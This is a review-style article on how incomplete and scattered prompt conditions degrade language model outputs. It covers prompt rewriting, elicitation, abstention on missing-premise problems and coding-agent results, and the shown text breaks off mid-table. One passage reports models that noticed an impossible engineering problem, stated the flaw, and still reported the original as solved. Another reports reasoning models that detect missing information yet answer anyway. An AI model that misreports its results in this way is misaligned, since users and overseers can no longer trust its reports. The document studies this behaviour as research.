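# Incomplete and Fragmented Task Descriptions: Their Effect on Language Models and the Results of Prompt Rewriting

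## Missing and scattered conditions in a task description

Large language models produce text, including program code, in reply to a written request called a prompt. For many tasks, the prompt is the only information the model has about what the user wants. People nevertheless write prompts much as they speak, leaving out what seems obvious and adding conditions as they think of them. Either habit can cause a model to fail at a problem it would have solved from a complete description. A common remedy is to have a program reword the prompt before a model answers it. Rewording can bring together conditions that the user stated in different places, but it cannot recover a condition that the user never stated and that nothing else in the prompt suggests.

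### Conditions that are missing

An underspecified prompt omits requirements that matter, so different outputs could satisfy its wording. This definition follows *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which describes omitted "essential requirements" that leave room for "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors". Every prompt leaves something out, but an omission counts only if it affects whether the output is acceptable, and most do not. A fully specified prompt states every condition needed to judge the answer.

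Yang and colleagues illustrate the fault with a developer who builds a travel adviser on top of a language model. In the prompt, the developer describes the task, asks for a friendly tone, forbids the model to handle bookings and tells it to clarify ambiguous preferences, but doesn't mention visas or weather. A customer then asks for a seven-day trip to China in July. An itinerary fits the prompt whether or not it mentions the entry requirements, but a customer without a visa may not get into the country.

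Such gaps remain because developers usually start from a short prompt, look at some outputs and add an instruction when something goes wrong. A few trial runs rarely expose a missing requirement that applies only sometimes, like the visa reminder, or one that a model seldom breaks but must never break, like not suggesting dangerous activities. Other requirements, such as keeping the suggested sights close together, are hard to check by eye. These gaps matter less to a person with a one-off question, who needs only one satisfactory answer, than to a developer, whose prompt has to work for customers the developer never sees.

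A school arithmetic problem shows the fault in miniature. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took it from a collection of elementary word problems. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60 for a fight with his sister. How long will he need? Two every 15 minutes is 8 an hour, so the pile grows by 12 an hour:

60 / (20 − 8) = 5 hours

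Removing the melting from the question changes the answer to 60 / 20 = 3 hours. The arithmetic is correct, but the answer is wrong for Jay, whose snowballs still melt. The shortened text leaves the melting rate open, so 4 hours would be right if 5 snowballs melted each hour, and 6 hours if 10 did. But the text looks complete, and the solver (the model that answers the prompt) has no particular reason to check for a gap. Removing the target of 60 instead leaves an obvious gap, because no number can then answer the question. Removing only the sister doesn't change the answer, so the prompt is still fully specified.

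### Conditions that are scattered

A fragmented description contains all the needed conditions but spreads them across a prompt or several messages. Laban and colleagues split the snowball problem into five pieces. The first is the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the fight. The other four are single sentences about his sister, the rate of 20 snowballs an hour, the target of 60 and the melting.

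Laban and colleagues also define formally when such a split is valid. They treat a request as a main intent plus the clarifications needed to work out the intended answer. Together, the pieces must preserve the original intent and clarifications, and the order of the pieces after the first must not matter. Scattering the conditions in this way leaves the answer at 5 hours but makes it harder to reach, because the solver has to combine the melting and the production rate from different places. When the pieces arrive as separate messages, the solver may also answer 3 before learning about the melting. Laban and colleagues measured an average relative performance loss of 39% in conversations of this kind.

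A single prompt can also be fragmented. *StoryCoder* (Jang, Han and Yoo, 2026) uses "fragmented" and "scattered" to describe programming problems whose rules, limits and examples are all present but poorly connected.

The field has no settled vocabulary. Laban and colleagues call their conversations "underspecified" because every message before the last leaves out information that comes later. Once the last message arrives, nothing is missing, and the conversation as a whole is a fragmented description. One way to tell an incomplete description from a fragmented one is to ask whether a careful reader with unlimited time could work out the intended answer from everything the user wrote. The reader could do this with Jay's five messages, but not if the message about melting were deleted. The request would then be both incomplete and fragmented.

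### Finding the intent and carrying it out

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, split a model's performance into two parts: working out what the user wants, and doing it. In symbols,

P(response | text) = Σ P(response | intent) × P(intent | text)

where the sum runs over every intent that the text might express. P(intent | text) is the weight that the model gives to one reading of the text. P(response | intent) is the chance that it produces a certain response if that reading is the one it works from.

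Suppose Jay's question has two readings: either nothing melts, or 8 snowballs melt each hour. Suppose also that the solver gets the arithmetic right 95% of the time and never reaches the right answer, 5 hours, from the no-melting reading. If the scattered text leads it to the melting reading with probability 0.70, its chance of answering correctly is 0.95 × 0.70 + 0 × 0.30 = 0.665. The table repeats the calculation for other cases, using invented probabilities.

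| What the solver receives | Chance of the melting reading | Chance of correct arithmetic | Chance of answering 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full problem in one place | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.931 |
| The same conditions, scattered | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.665 |
| The problem without the melting | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| The problem without the melting, better solver | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.099 |

When the problem omits the melting, better arithmetic raises the chance of the right answer only from 9.5% to 9.9%, because nearly all of the loss comes from misreading the problem. The 0.10 chance of a correct reading is itself too high, since the solver would have to guess both that the snow melts and how fast.

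The formula assumes, as Liu and colleagues state, that given the intent, the wording of the text makes no further difference to the response. This assumption does little harm when conditions are missing, but it is doubtful when they are scattered. A solver may identify exactly what Jay wants and still make a mistake because the figures are far apart, in which case the text causes a loss that shows up in the execution. Jang and colleagues report fewer implementation errors after a rewrite meant to reorganise the problem. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, similarly distinguish a "Prompt Interpreter" from a "Base Solver". They stress that the distinction is a tool of analysis and that a real model need not contain two such parts.

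### What a rewriter can know

A rewriter is the model or program that turns the user's text into a new prompt. It may be the same model as the solver, and if it sees only the user's prompt, it works under the same limit. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves this limit for language models in general. Let X be the prompt and Y the output that the user wants. The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain Y is before anyone sees the prompt, and the mutual information I(X;Y) measures how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. Majumdar defines a reliability ceiling,

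R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

and shows that no model can exceed it, whatever its size or design. The proof uses a standard theorem, the data processing inequality: whatever a system computes from X alone cannot contain more information about Y than X does. A rewritten prompt is one more thing that a system computes from X, so the inequality covers it too.

Suppose 100 people send the snowball question without mentioning melting. For 90 of them, no snowballs melt. For the other 10, including Jay, 8 melt each hour. The texts are identical, so a model can't tell Jay from the 90. Its best policy is to answer 3 every time, which is right for 90 people and wrong for 10. About 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain per person, compared with 1 bit for an even split, and no rewording can reduce that uncertainty.

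General knowledge here means knowledge of the 90–10 split. A rewriter that knows what people usually mean by such questions can pick the likelier reading and pass it on to a solver that knows less. Liu and colleagues object that a larger model merely fits the "average user" more closely. That describes Jay's problem, but 90 people in 100 get what they want, and Yang and colleagues found that models often satisfy requirements that nobody wrote down. The limit allows good guesses, but not guesses that differ between two people who send the same words in the same circumstances.

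In a medical example from Mguni and colleagues, a patient's pain has a severity between 0 and 1, but the patient reports it as a whole number from 1 to 10. Severities of 0.41 and 0.49 are both reported as 5. If the right treatment depends on the exact severity, a model can do no better than aim for the middle of the interval, so some error remains even with unlimited data and a perfect solver. Coarser reports leave more error. A ten-point scale is fairly fine, whereas omitting the sentence about melting changes Jay's answer by two hours.

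Majumdar divides the information missing from a prompt into a resolvable part, which someone could in principle supply, and a subjective part with no fixed value, such as taste in creative writing. Jay's melting rate belongs to the resolvable part. Majumdar proves that extra context never lowers the highest achievable score and raises it by at most the resolvable part. An actual model's score can still fall, because a longer prompt gives the model more instructions to lose track of.

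A model can get the extra information from the project it is working on, the user's earlier conversations, or the user. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who writes "this crashes on empty input—fix it" to a coding agent, a model that can read and edit a software project's files. The user does not say what should happen on empty input, but the project's code may show how it handles similar cases. Liu and colleagues use the user's earlier conversations. Their theory concerns details that are "simply absent" from the current conversation, but their test conversations, adapted from Laban and colleagues, supply all the conditions by the end. Their experiments are therefore better evidence about scattered conditions than about missing ones. The user is the most direct source, since the model can ask them a question.

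### Three kinds of repair

A restating rewrite reorganises or rewords what the user said without adding requirements. It would gather the problem in Jay's five messages into one place. In the invented figures above, this would raise the chance of the right reading from 0.70 towards 0.98. But if the text leaves out the melting, even a perfect restatement gives a problem whose natural answer is 3. Jang and colleagues' method is a restating rewrite, at least in its aim. A model recasts a programming problem as a short narrative with an overview, constraints and examples, and a solver then works from the narrative.

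A gap-filling rewrite adds requirements that the user did not state. The rewriter may infer them or take them from another source, such as a code repository or the user's history. Only another source can provide new information about this particular user. Inference turns a likely guess into an explicit instruction, such as "assume that no snowballs melt". This can help a solver that would otherwise choose a less likely reading. It does harm when the guess is wrong, since the solver may be unable to distinguish the rewriter's additions from the user's own words.

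Elicitation means asking the user for what is missing. "Do any of them melt?" would be enough, provided that Jay answers with the rate. In *Asking Questions the Right Way*, Sankar, Yadav and colleagues (2026) tried an interviewing system on four people. For one travel plan, it drew out a fixed budget and a digestive condition, which no rewording of the opening request could have supplied. Sankar and colleagues call it hallucination when a system infers missing requirements. That is fair for a private budget, but it seems too strong for requirements that most users share or that are documented in a repository.

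Asking works only if the system notices that something is missing and the user knows the answer and is willing to give it. Jay's reply also arrives as a separate message, so a restating step may still have to combine it with the rest of the problem.

### How studies score the results

Studies of code generation often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

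pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A solver that succeeds one time in five has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@10 of 89%. A solver can therefore score well on pass@10 even when the task is missing a condition. If Jay's question were a programming task and each attempt had the 9.5% chance from the table, ten independent attempts would include a correct one 63% of the time, because some would adopt the melting reading by chance. A user who takes the first program would still get a correct one less than one time in ten. A gain in pass@10 may come from more varied attempts, with little improvement in the typical one.

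Researchers usually measure coding agents by their resolution rate, the share of software tasks for which the agent's code change passes the task's tests. Kim and colleagues use this measure on tasks from public software projects. The tests check for one intended behaviour, so an agent fails if it interprets a sparse request in another reasonable way. A low rate may therefore reflect poor programming or a different reading of the request.

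Changes in either measure can be given in percentage points or in relative terms. A rise from 40% to 50% is a gain of 10 percentage points, or 25% in relative terms. Kim and colleagues report that including the desired behaviour in a bug report raised the resolution rate by 8 points, or 17% in relative terms, which implies a starting rate of about 47%. Readers cannot convert one form into the other without the starting rate, and averaging complicates the conversion further. Laban and colleagues describe a fall from 90% to 65%, which is 25 points or 28% in relative terms, but they also report an average drop of 39%. They calculated that figure by averaging the relative loss of each model on each task, so a fall from 30 to 15 counts as 50% although it is only 15 points.

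## How models fill in requirements the prompt leaves out

A model usually answers even when the prompt is incomplete, and its answer fills in every missing requirement, whether or not the user would have agreed with the choice. Sometimes the answer happens to match what the user wanted, but a small change to the prompt or an update to the model can change that. A model may also misinterpret the prompt the same way every time, or detect that something is missing and answer regardless.

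### How often models meet unstated requirements

Yang and colleagues tested three tasks: explaining a piece of code, advising on a trip and writing a product description. They drew up 20 requirements for each. They took some from developers' existing prompts and generated the others by having GPT-4o brainstorm possible failures and look for faults in other models' answers. The researchers kept the GPT-4o suggestions that at least one of three human annotators thought important.

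Every prompt consisted of a one-line task description and 10 of the task's 20 requirements. The researchers rotated the selection so that each requirement appeared in half of the prompts. They ran each prompt on 100 test inputs with Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Automatic validators (short programs, or a language model with a written checklist) judged every answer against all 20 requirements, including the 10 that the prompt left out. A person reviewed 1,095 of these judgements and agreed with about 95.6% of them.

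When a prompt omitted a requirement, the share of answers that met it was 22.6 percentage points lower on average, and 93.1 points lower in the worst case. Yet the models still met many unstated requirements. Yang and colleagues say that a model can "guess" a requirement if, without instruction, its answers meet that requirement at least 98% of the time. This was true for 41.1% of the combinations of requirement, prompt and model. Much of this behaviour is probably habit rather than guessing. For example, a model that opens every explanation with a summary most likely learned to do so in training and would do it for any user.

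The rate varied widely with the kind of requirement. The table groups the same 60 requirements by subject, by scope and by origin.

| Kind of requirement | Number out of 60 | Guessed when unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 5 | 70.7% |
| Content | 45 | 39.9% |
| Style | 10 | 32.0% |
| Applies to every input | 36 | 53.2% |
| Applies only under some condition | 24 | 22.9% |
| Taken from developers' prompts | 21 | 65.2% |
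| Brainstormed | 14 | 40.0% |
| Found by error analysis | 25 | 21.5% |

Format requirements, such as avoiding special characters, are the easiest to guess because most users want much the same thing. But the 70.7% figure comes from only five requirements. Conditional requirements, such as warning about the weather, are much harder, and the 22.9% figure probably overstates the models' performance because the validators count a conditional requirement as met whenever its condition does not arise. If a fifth of customers were travelling abroad, an adviser that never mentioned visas would still score 80%, even though it failed every customer who needed the reminder.

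Developers' prompts mostly stated things the models would have done anyway. Only 3 of the 21 requirements from those prompts are conditional, compared with 21 of the other 39. Developers therefore tended to leave out conditional requirements, which are the kind that models miss.

The overall rate depends heavily on which requirements the researchers choose. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with health advice and lesson planning, the models guessed only 25.1% of the unstated requirements. Answers to those two tasks met stated requirements 83.6% of the time and unstated ones 59.5%.

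### Changes in the prompt or the model

A model may guess an unstated requirement correctly under one prompt and miss it under another. Models guessed correctly in 41.1% of all cases, but at least one combination of model and prompt did so for 65% of the requirements. The satisfaction rate of an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9 points across prompts, more than twice that of a stated one.

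The task description stayed the same, so much of this variation must come from the other requirements in the prompt. How often models met stated requirements also varied, partly because some of those requirements conflict. For example, asking for a beginner-friendly explanation made models less likely to describe how the code handles errors. When Yang and colleagues excluded all conflicting requirements, the deviation fell to 0.8 points for stated requirements but stayed above 7 for unstated ones. Whether models gave safety advice for solo travellers, for instance, depended on the rest of the prompt, even though this requirement conflicted with no other.

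Model updates had a similar effect. Yang and colleagues compared three successive versions each of GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. Behaviour usually stayed stable or improved after an update, but it got worse in 22.9% of cases. Drops of more than 20 points affected 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that readers could skim. A developer who had never asked for skimmable text would have had no particular reason to test for it.

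Reading a few outputs is unlikely to reveal such a change. Suppose a requirement is relevant to a share r of inputs, the model violates it in a share v of those, and the developer notices a share n of the violations. Each example that the developer reads then exposes the problem with probability p = r × v × n. The number of examples needed to find it with 95% probability is

N = log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

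If the requirement matters for 20% of inputs, the model breaks it on half of those, and the developer notices every violation, then p = 0.1 and N = 29. The developer would have to read 29 examples again after every change to the prompt or the model. Stating every requirement does not easily solve this, because models follow long lists less reliably.

The models in the main experiments date from 2024 and early 2025 and are now far behind the best ones. Stronger models probably guess more of the unstated requirements. In the same tests, o3-mini guessed 44.7% of them, about a fifth more than Llama-3.3-70B. Yang and colleagues found similar patterns with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a somewhat newer reasoning model. But a higher guess rate does not protect a developer when the model is updated, because the next version may guess different requirements.

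### Sensitivity to wording

Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can change a model's accuracy, an effect known as prompt sensitivity. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this effect to missing instructions. Many earlier studies gave a model a text to classify without stating the task or the labels to choose from. The prompt might contain only a film review, leaving the model to infer that it should reply "positive" or "negative".

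Pecher and colleagues compared ten minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and the permitted labels, using three text-classification datasets and four multiple-choice ones. On the multiple-choice questions, where even the minimal prompts listed the options, accuracy typically varied by 20–30% across minimal prompts but only 2–3% across prompts with full instructions. Average accuracy rose by only about 3%, so the instructions mainly made results more consistent.

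Part of the explanation is how researchers determine a model's answer. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A common grading method compares only the probabilities of the label words and takes the most probable label as the answer, even if the model would almost never write it. With minimal prompts, the label probabilities in LLaMA-3.1-8B were between 10⁻³¹ and 10⁻⁵. If "positive" has a probability of 0.00002 and "negative" 0.00001, the method records "positive", but a slight change of wording can easily reverse their order. Across prompts for this model, higher label probabilities went with higher accuracy (a correlation of 0.757), but the relationship was weaker in two other models (0.532 and 0.337).

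Pecher and colleagues also used probing, training a separate classifier to predict the correct label from the model's internal activity. On the two simpler classification datasets, these classifiers did almost as well with minimal prompts as with full ones, so the information was present inside the model even when its output didn't show it. On multiple-choice questions, minimal prompts lowered the classifiers' accuracy by about 10% on average, so the omission seems to have affected the model's processing as well as its output.

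Omission does not explain every result. On a dataset of news articles, every model did worse with full prompts than with minimal ones, at least when scored by comparing label probabilities. Two of the models did worse with full prompts on all three classification datasets. The models were small (3 to 13 billion parameters), and the full prompts differed from the minimal ones in wording and length as well as content. Still, two solved examples per label removed most of the sensitivity, often without any instruction. Such examples convey the task and the labels indirectly, so they should help if omission is the main cause.

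### When repeated samples agree

If omissions make answers vary, variation might be a sign that a prompt is incomplete. Some coding tools use this idea by generating several programs from one prompt, running them all on the same inputs, and asking the user a question only if the programs behave differently.

In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested the idea with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. They mainly used 378 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks. They took versions that other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They treated two programs as equivalent if both gave the same output on every test input.

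On average, the programs disagreed more when the descriptions were faulty. Richter and Papadakis measured the chance that two sampled programs would behave differently on a random test input, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it rose by a factor of 2.79. But on 50.3% to 73.0% of the faulty MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the type of fault, all ten sampled programs still behaved alike. For incomplete descriptions alone, the figure was 66.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 56.1% for GPT-4.1-mini and 50.3% for Qwen3-32B.

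Richter and Papadakis call this semantic collapse. It does no harm if the shared behaviour is the one the user wanted. In one of the original MBPP tasks, however, the program must find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number, whether whole or decimal, on every attempt, but passing the task's tests requires the largest whole number. GPT-4.1-mini produced ten programs with the same wrong behaviour on 32.3% of the tasks with incomplete descriptions. These were more than half of the tasks on which its programs agreed.

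Agreement among a model's answers shows that it strongly prefers one reading of the text, even though the text may allow others. Suppose a model receives Jay's snowball question without the melting and assumes no melting 98% of the time. Ignoring arithmetic errors, the probability that ten attempts all give 3 hours is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, regardless of what Jay wanted. If the model assumes no melting only 90% of the time, the probability is still 35%.

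More samples help only a little. The formula for N above also applies here, with p as the chance that a new sample behaves differently. After ten identical programs, we can be 95% confident only that p is below about 26%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 samples per task. Richter and Papadakis estimate that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all 378 tasks would then cost over $391. With 25 samples, the programs still agreed on 43.4% to 59.5% of the incomplete tasks. Even 300 matching programs would show only that the model rarely produces an alternative, which might be the one the user wanted.

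Programs can also agree on a wrong answer because the task is difficult. On the original tasks of LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, all ten programs behaved in the same wrong way 18% to 32% of the time, and making the descriptions vaguer hardly changed this. Richter and Papadakis conclude that disagreement measures a model's uncertainty, whatever the source. A tool can reasonably ask a question when the programs disagree, but it should not skip the question just because they agree.

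### Problems with a missing premise

A travel plan that omits the visa reminder is still a travel plan. Researchers have also tested models on problems that lack a fact without which no answer is justified. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define these formally. Let F(P, Q) be the set of answers to a question Q that follow logically from a set of premises P. Removing one premise leaves a smaller set P′, and the result is a missing-premise problem if

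|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1

The full problem had exactly one valid answer, and the reduced problem does not. Removing the target of 60 from Jay's problem clearly has this effect, but removing the melting leaves a problem that still looks complete. Fan and colleagues had people check the shortened school problems and discard any that were still solvable, so their tests mostly cover gaps that a careful reader can see. A model could do well on these tests and still fail to notice that a detail like the melting is missing.

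Fan and colleagues removed one number from each of 582 school arithmetic problems, then recorded how much models wrote and how often they abstained, which was the desired response. Abstaining meant pointing out the gap and either declining to answer or asking for the missing number.

| Model | Tokens written, full problem | Tokens written, number missing | Abstained when number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
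| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a number was missing, and all of them except o1 abstained less often than the other two models. In 95.5% of its responses, DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt that the problem was solvable, on average by about the second step of its reasoning. It then reread the question, tried out assumptions and still usually gave an answer.

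Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how often a model detects missing information and how often it then abstains. They trained a Qwen3 reasoning model with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good responses, on data that included problems with missing premises. Abstention rose from 21.1% to 63.6%, but the trained model detected the missing information in 77.8% of cases, so it answered roughly one question in seven despite detecting the problem. Gu and colleagues nearly eliminated this failure by training models to label a question answerable or unanswerable before trying to solve it.

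Training for reasoning appears to be part of the cause. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with chat versions from the same families. The reasoning versions were better at answering than at abstaining, whereas the chat versions tended to be better at abstaining. The reasoning models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning. They also abstained less accurately than people did, even though their prompt warned that information might be missing. That comparison is somewhat uneven, because people chose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable", while the models had to point out missing information themselves in free text.

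One likely reason models fill in missing requirements is that training on complete problems rewards only definite answers. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, trained Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on 274 problems with missing or altered premises. In one, a contestant scores 29 points on ten questions, but the points for a right or wrong answer have been removed from the problem. A response scores 0 for silently inventing the missing fact, 25 for stating an assumption, 50 for abstaining, 75 for giving a formula that contains the unknown and 100 for asking. The model's average score fell from 22.81 to 8.66 after the training. Part of this drop may be the loss of recently learned behavior, since the starting model had just been fine-tuned on the researchers' synthetic data. Llama-3.1-8B, which did not have that fine-tuning, rose slightly from 3.28 to 6.18.

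Tong and colleagues' results also suggest that the problem comes more from default behaviour than from ability. On a separate set of unanswerable problems, the Qwen model with answer-only training scored 8.84 on the same scale. When the prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if it did not know, the model did so 74% of the time. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the difference is too large to come from scoring alone.

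The default can also change with very little training. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) describes training a model on a single problem about a payphone, with the sentence giving the initial rate removed. This made the model abstain more on other problems. Training on the same problem with the sentence restored produced no such gain, so the effect came from removing the sentence rather than from the problem's topic or wording.

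### Newer models

Newer models can be very good at rejecting faulty problems when the fault is a contradiction. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 mechanics problems made physically impossible by changing one value or assumption. The prompt did not warn of flaws, but every reply had to end with "solved" or "cannot solve". Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30, while Sonnet 5 rejected only 3. Three other recent models failed to reject the problem in 12 of their 90 replies. In 11 of those 12, the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected version and still reported the original as solved, so a program that read only the final status would have missed the warning.

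These results may not carry over to omissions, because a model can find a contradiction by comparing two statements in the text, while an omission leaves it nothing to compare. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) makes a similar point about ambiguity: the wording of an ambiguous request contains its competing readings, whereas a model can fill an omission by silently assuming a value. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) reports that models, including GPT-5, handle explicit conflicts far better than missing information. On Tong and colleagues' 274 problems, GPT-5 scored 20.07, the highest of the models tested without further training, but a model that stated an assumption every time would have scored 25. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so current models may do better.

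Longer tasks show the same tendency. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested deep research agents, which search for sources and write up what they find, on requests with important details missing. Every agent most often answered without recognising the gap. When agents did recognise one, they usually stated an assumption and carried on, and only sometimes asked the user. In three of the four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that had not noticed the gap. Agents may notice the largest gaps most often, so the greater loss may come from the size of the gaps rather than from stating assumptions. A stated assumption also gives the user something to correct.

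## What sparse descriptions cost in programming tasks

Programming tasks are convenient for measuring the effect of omissions because researchers can run the resulting code against a fixed set of tests. They can give a model a fuller and a sparser description of the same task and compare how often its programs pass. In such comparisons, the loss ranges from almost nothing to over 40% of the original score, depending mostly on what is missing and whether the model can find it elsewhere.

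### Short functions

In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) took two collections of short Python tasks, HumanEval (164 tasks) and MBPP (974), and had GPT-4 write incomplete, ambiguous and contradictory versions of the descriptions. One MBPP task asks for the n smallest items in a dataset. The incomplete version asks only for "items", the ambiguous one for "the smallest of a data group", and the contradictory one for both the n smallest items and a single item. Five researchers reviewed the altered descriptions, rated 85% as natural and found the intended fault in 93%. The team corrected the rest by hand.

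Seven models then wrote a program for each description, and a program counted as correct if it passed the original tests. The table gives their average pass@1.

| Description | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.7% | 42.1% |
| Incomplete | 45.5% | 24.3% |
| Ambiguous | 40.4% | 25.6% |
| Contradictory | 6.6% | 17.0% |

Incomplete descriptions cost 22.2 points on HumanEval and 17.8 on MBPP. In relative terms the loss is larger on MBPP, at 42% against 33%.

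The collapse on contradictory descriptions is less informative than it looks, because a program can follow the new instruction and fail the tests as a result. One description, for example, asks for the length of a string as text, while the tests expect a number. Some incomplete descriptions have a milder form of this problem. They lost the function's name, arguments and worked examples along with the condition, so a sensible program can fail because the tests call it in a way the description no longer mentions. Of the 3,114 runtime errors that Larbi and colleagues sorted, 2,573 were type errors, which Python raises when, for example, a function receives the wrong number of arguments. Incomplete descriptions produced 37% of these, compared with 22% for the originals.

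Larger models were not clearly more robust. With incomplete HumanEval descriptions, Qwen2.5-32B fell from 86.0% to 61.1%, and the 7B version fell from 79.3% to 56.1%. CodeLlama-7B lost only 12.8 points, but it started at 37.8%. GPT-4 lost the most on both HumanEval and MBPP, falling from 38.6% to 10.4% on the latter. Its programs nearly always ran without an error message, so a user would have had to test them to notice the fault. Repeating the request might not have exposed it either, since a model can misread a task the same way every time.

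All seven models are now old, and they may have seen these well-known tasks in training. Larbi and colleagues acknowledge that any rewording can stop a model from recalling a memorised solution, so some of the measured loss may come from the unfamiliar wording rather than the missing condition.

### What developers ask coding agents for

Larbi and colleagues had to invent the faults in their task descriptions, while Kim and colleagues began with SWE-chat, a public dataset of recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. They took the first request of each session and kept the 1,589 that asked for new code or for debugging. They discarded 871 of these, mostly because a model or a tool had written the text. That left 718 requests that people had typed themselves, 427 for bug fixes and 291 for new features.

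GPT-5.4 sorted the content of each request into categories based on the standard issue forms on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. A bug report can describe the problem, the steps to reproduce it, the desired behaviour and the environment (such as software versions). A feature request can describe the feature and the motivation for it. Either can include additional information, such as a link or a date.

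Among the real requests, 88% contained only a problem statement, with or without additional information. The share was 7% for tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks that researchers commonly use to compare coding agents. The next table shows how often each other kind of information appeared.

| Information | Real requests | Benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes: desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% |
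| Bug fixes: steps to reproduce | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Bug fixes: environment | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Bug fixes: additional information | 26.9% | 47.8% |
| Features: motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% |
| Features: additional information | 29.6% | 53.4% |

The 88% figure covers what developers type at the start of a session, and agents often receive more. The discarded requests included 523 plans that the coding agent Claude Code had drafted, which are probably more detailed than a typed sentence. Developers can also add conditions in later messages, which this count excludes.

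### The cost of a realistic request

Kim and colleagues measured the effect of sparse requests by removing one kind of information at a time from task descriptions, so they needed descriptions that contained every kind. Of 1,229 benchmark tasks, 302 qualified. Another 101 bug reports lacked only the environment, which the researchers filled in from the software container where the agent works. They rejected 22 of these 403 candidates in quality checks, which left 381 task families, 192 for bug fixes and 189 for features.

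Every variant within a family has the same code, tests and reference solution. GPT-5.4 first sorted the sentences of the original description into the categories without rewriting them. It then reworded them in the casual, imperative style of the real requests, leaving code and error messages intact. For the main comparison, each task appeared in one sparse form, and the mix of forms matched the proportions in SWE-chat. One task from the web framework Django became "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command."

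Seven models attempted each task three times, using the same simple agent program. The table gives their resolution rates and the change in percentage points.

| Model | Original | Realistic | Change, all tasks | Change, bug fixes | Change, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
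| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 | −10.2 | −0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 | −5.2 | −2.8 |

Every model did worse on the realistic requests, by an average of 6.4 points, or 13.6% of the original score. The average loss was 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on features. Six of the seven models also cost more to run, so the agents apparently searched longer but did not find everything they needed. The ranking changed too, with MiMo V2.5 Pro moving from fourth to second.

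This loss is much smaller than the one on HumanEval and MBPP. The models are newer, but they also work as agents that can read and run the project's code. A model writing a short function has no surrounding project in which to find a missing condition.

DeepSeek V4 Pro resolved 53.9% of the 381 tasks from the original descriptions, against 63.0% of the tasks that Kim and colleagues left out, so the selection did not favor easy tasks. However, removing details may do more damage in these tasks than in an average one, because people may write fuller reports when a problem is hard to understand without them.

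### Which details matter

Kim and colleagues then removed one kind of information at a time, using the two DeepSeek and two MiMo models. They started from a casually worded version that contained all the information. The changes below are in percentage points, each measured from the previous step.

| Step | Average change | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| **Bug fixes** | | |
| Casual wording, nothing removed | 0.0 | −1.6 to +0.9 |
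| Remove additional information | −1.8 | −3.5 to +0.7 |
| Remove environment | +0.7 | −2.3 to +3.3 |
| Remove steps to reproduce | −0.8 | −2.1 to +1.2 |
| Remove desired behaviour | −8.0 | −8.9 to −7.1 |
| **Features** | | |
| Casual wording, nothing removed | −1.8 | −3.9 to +0.7 |
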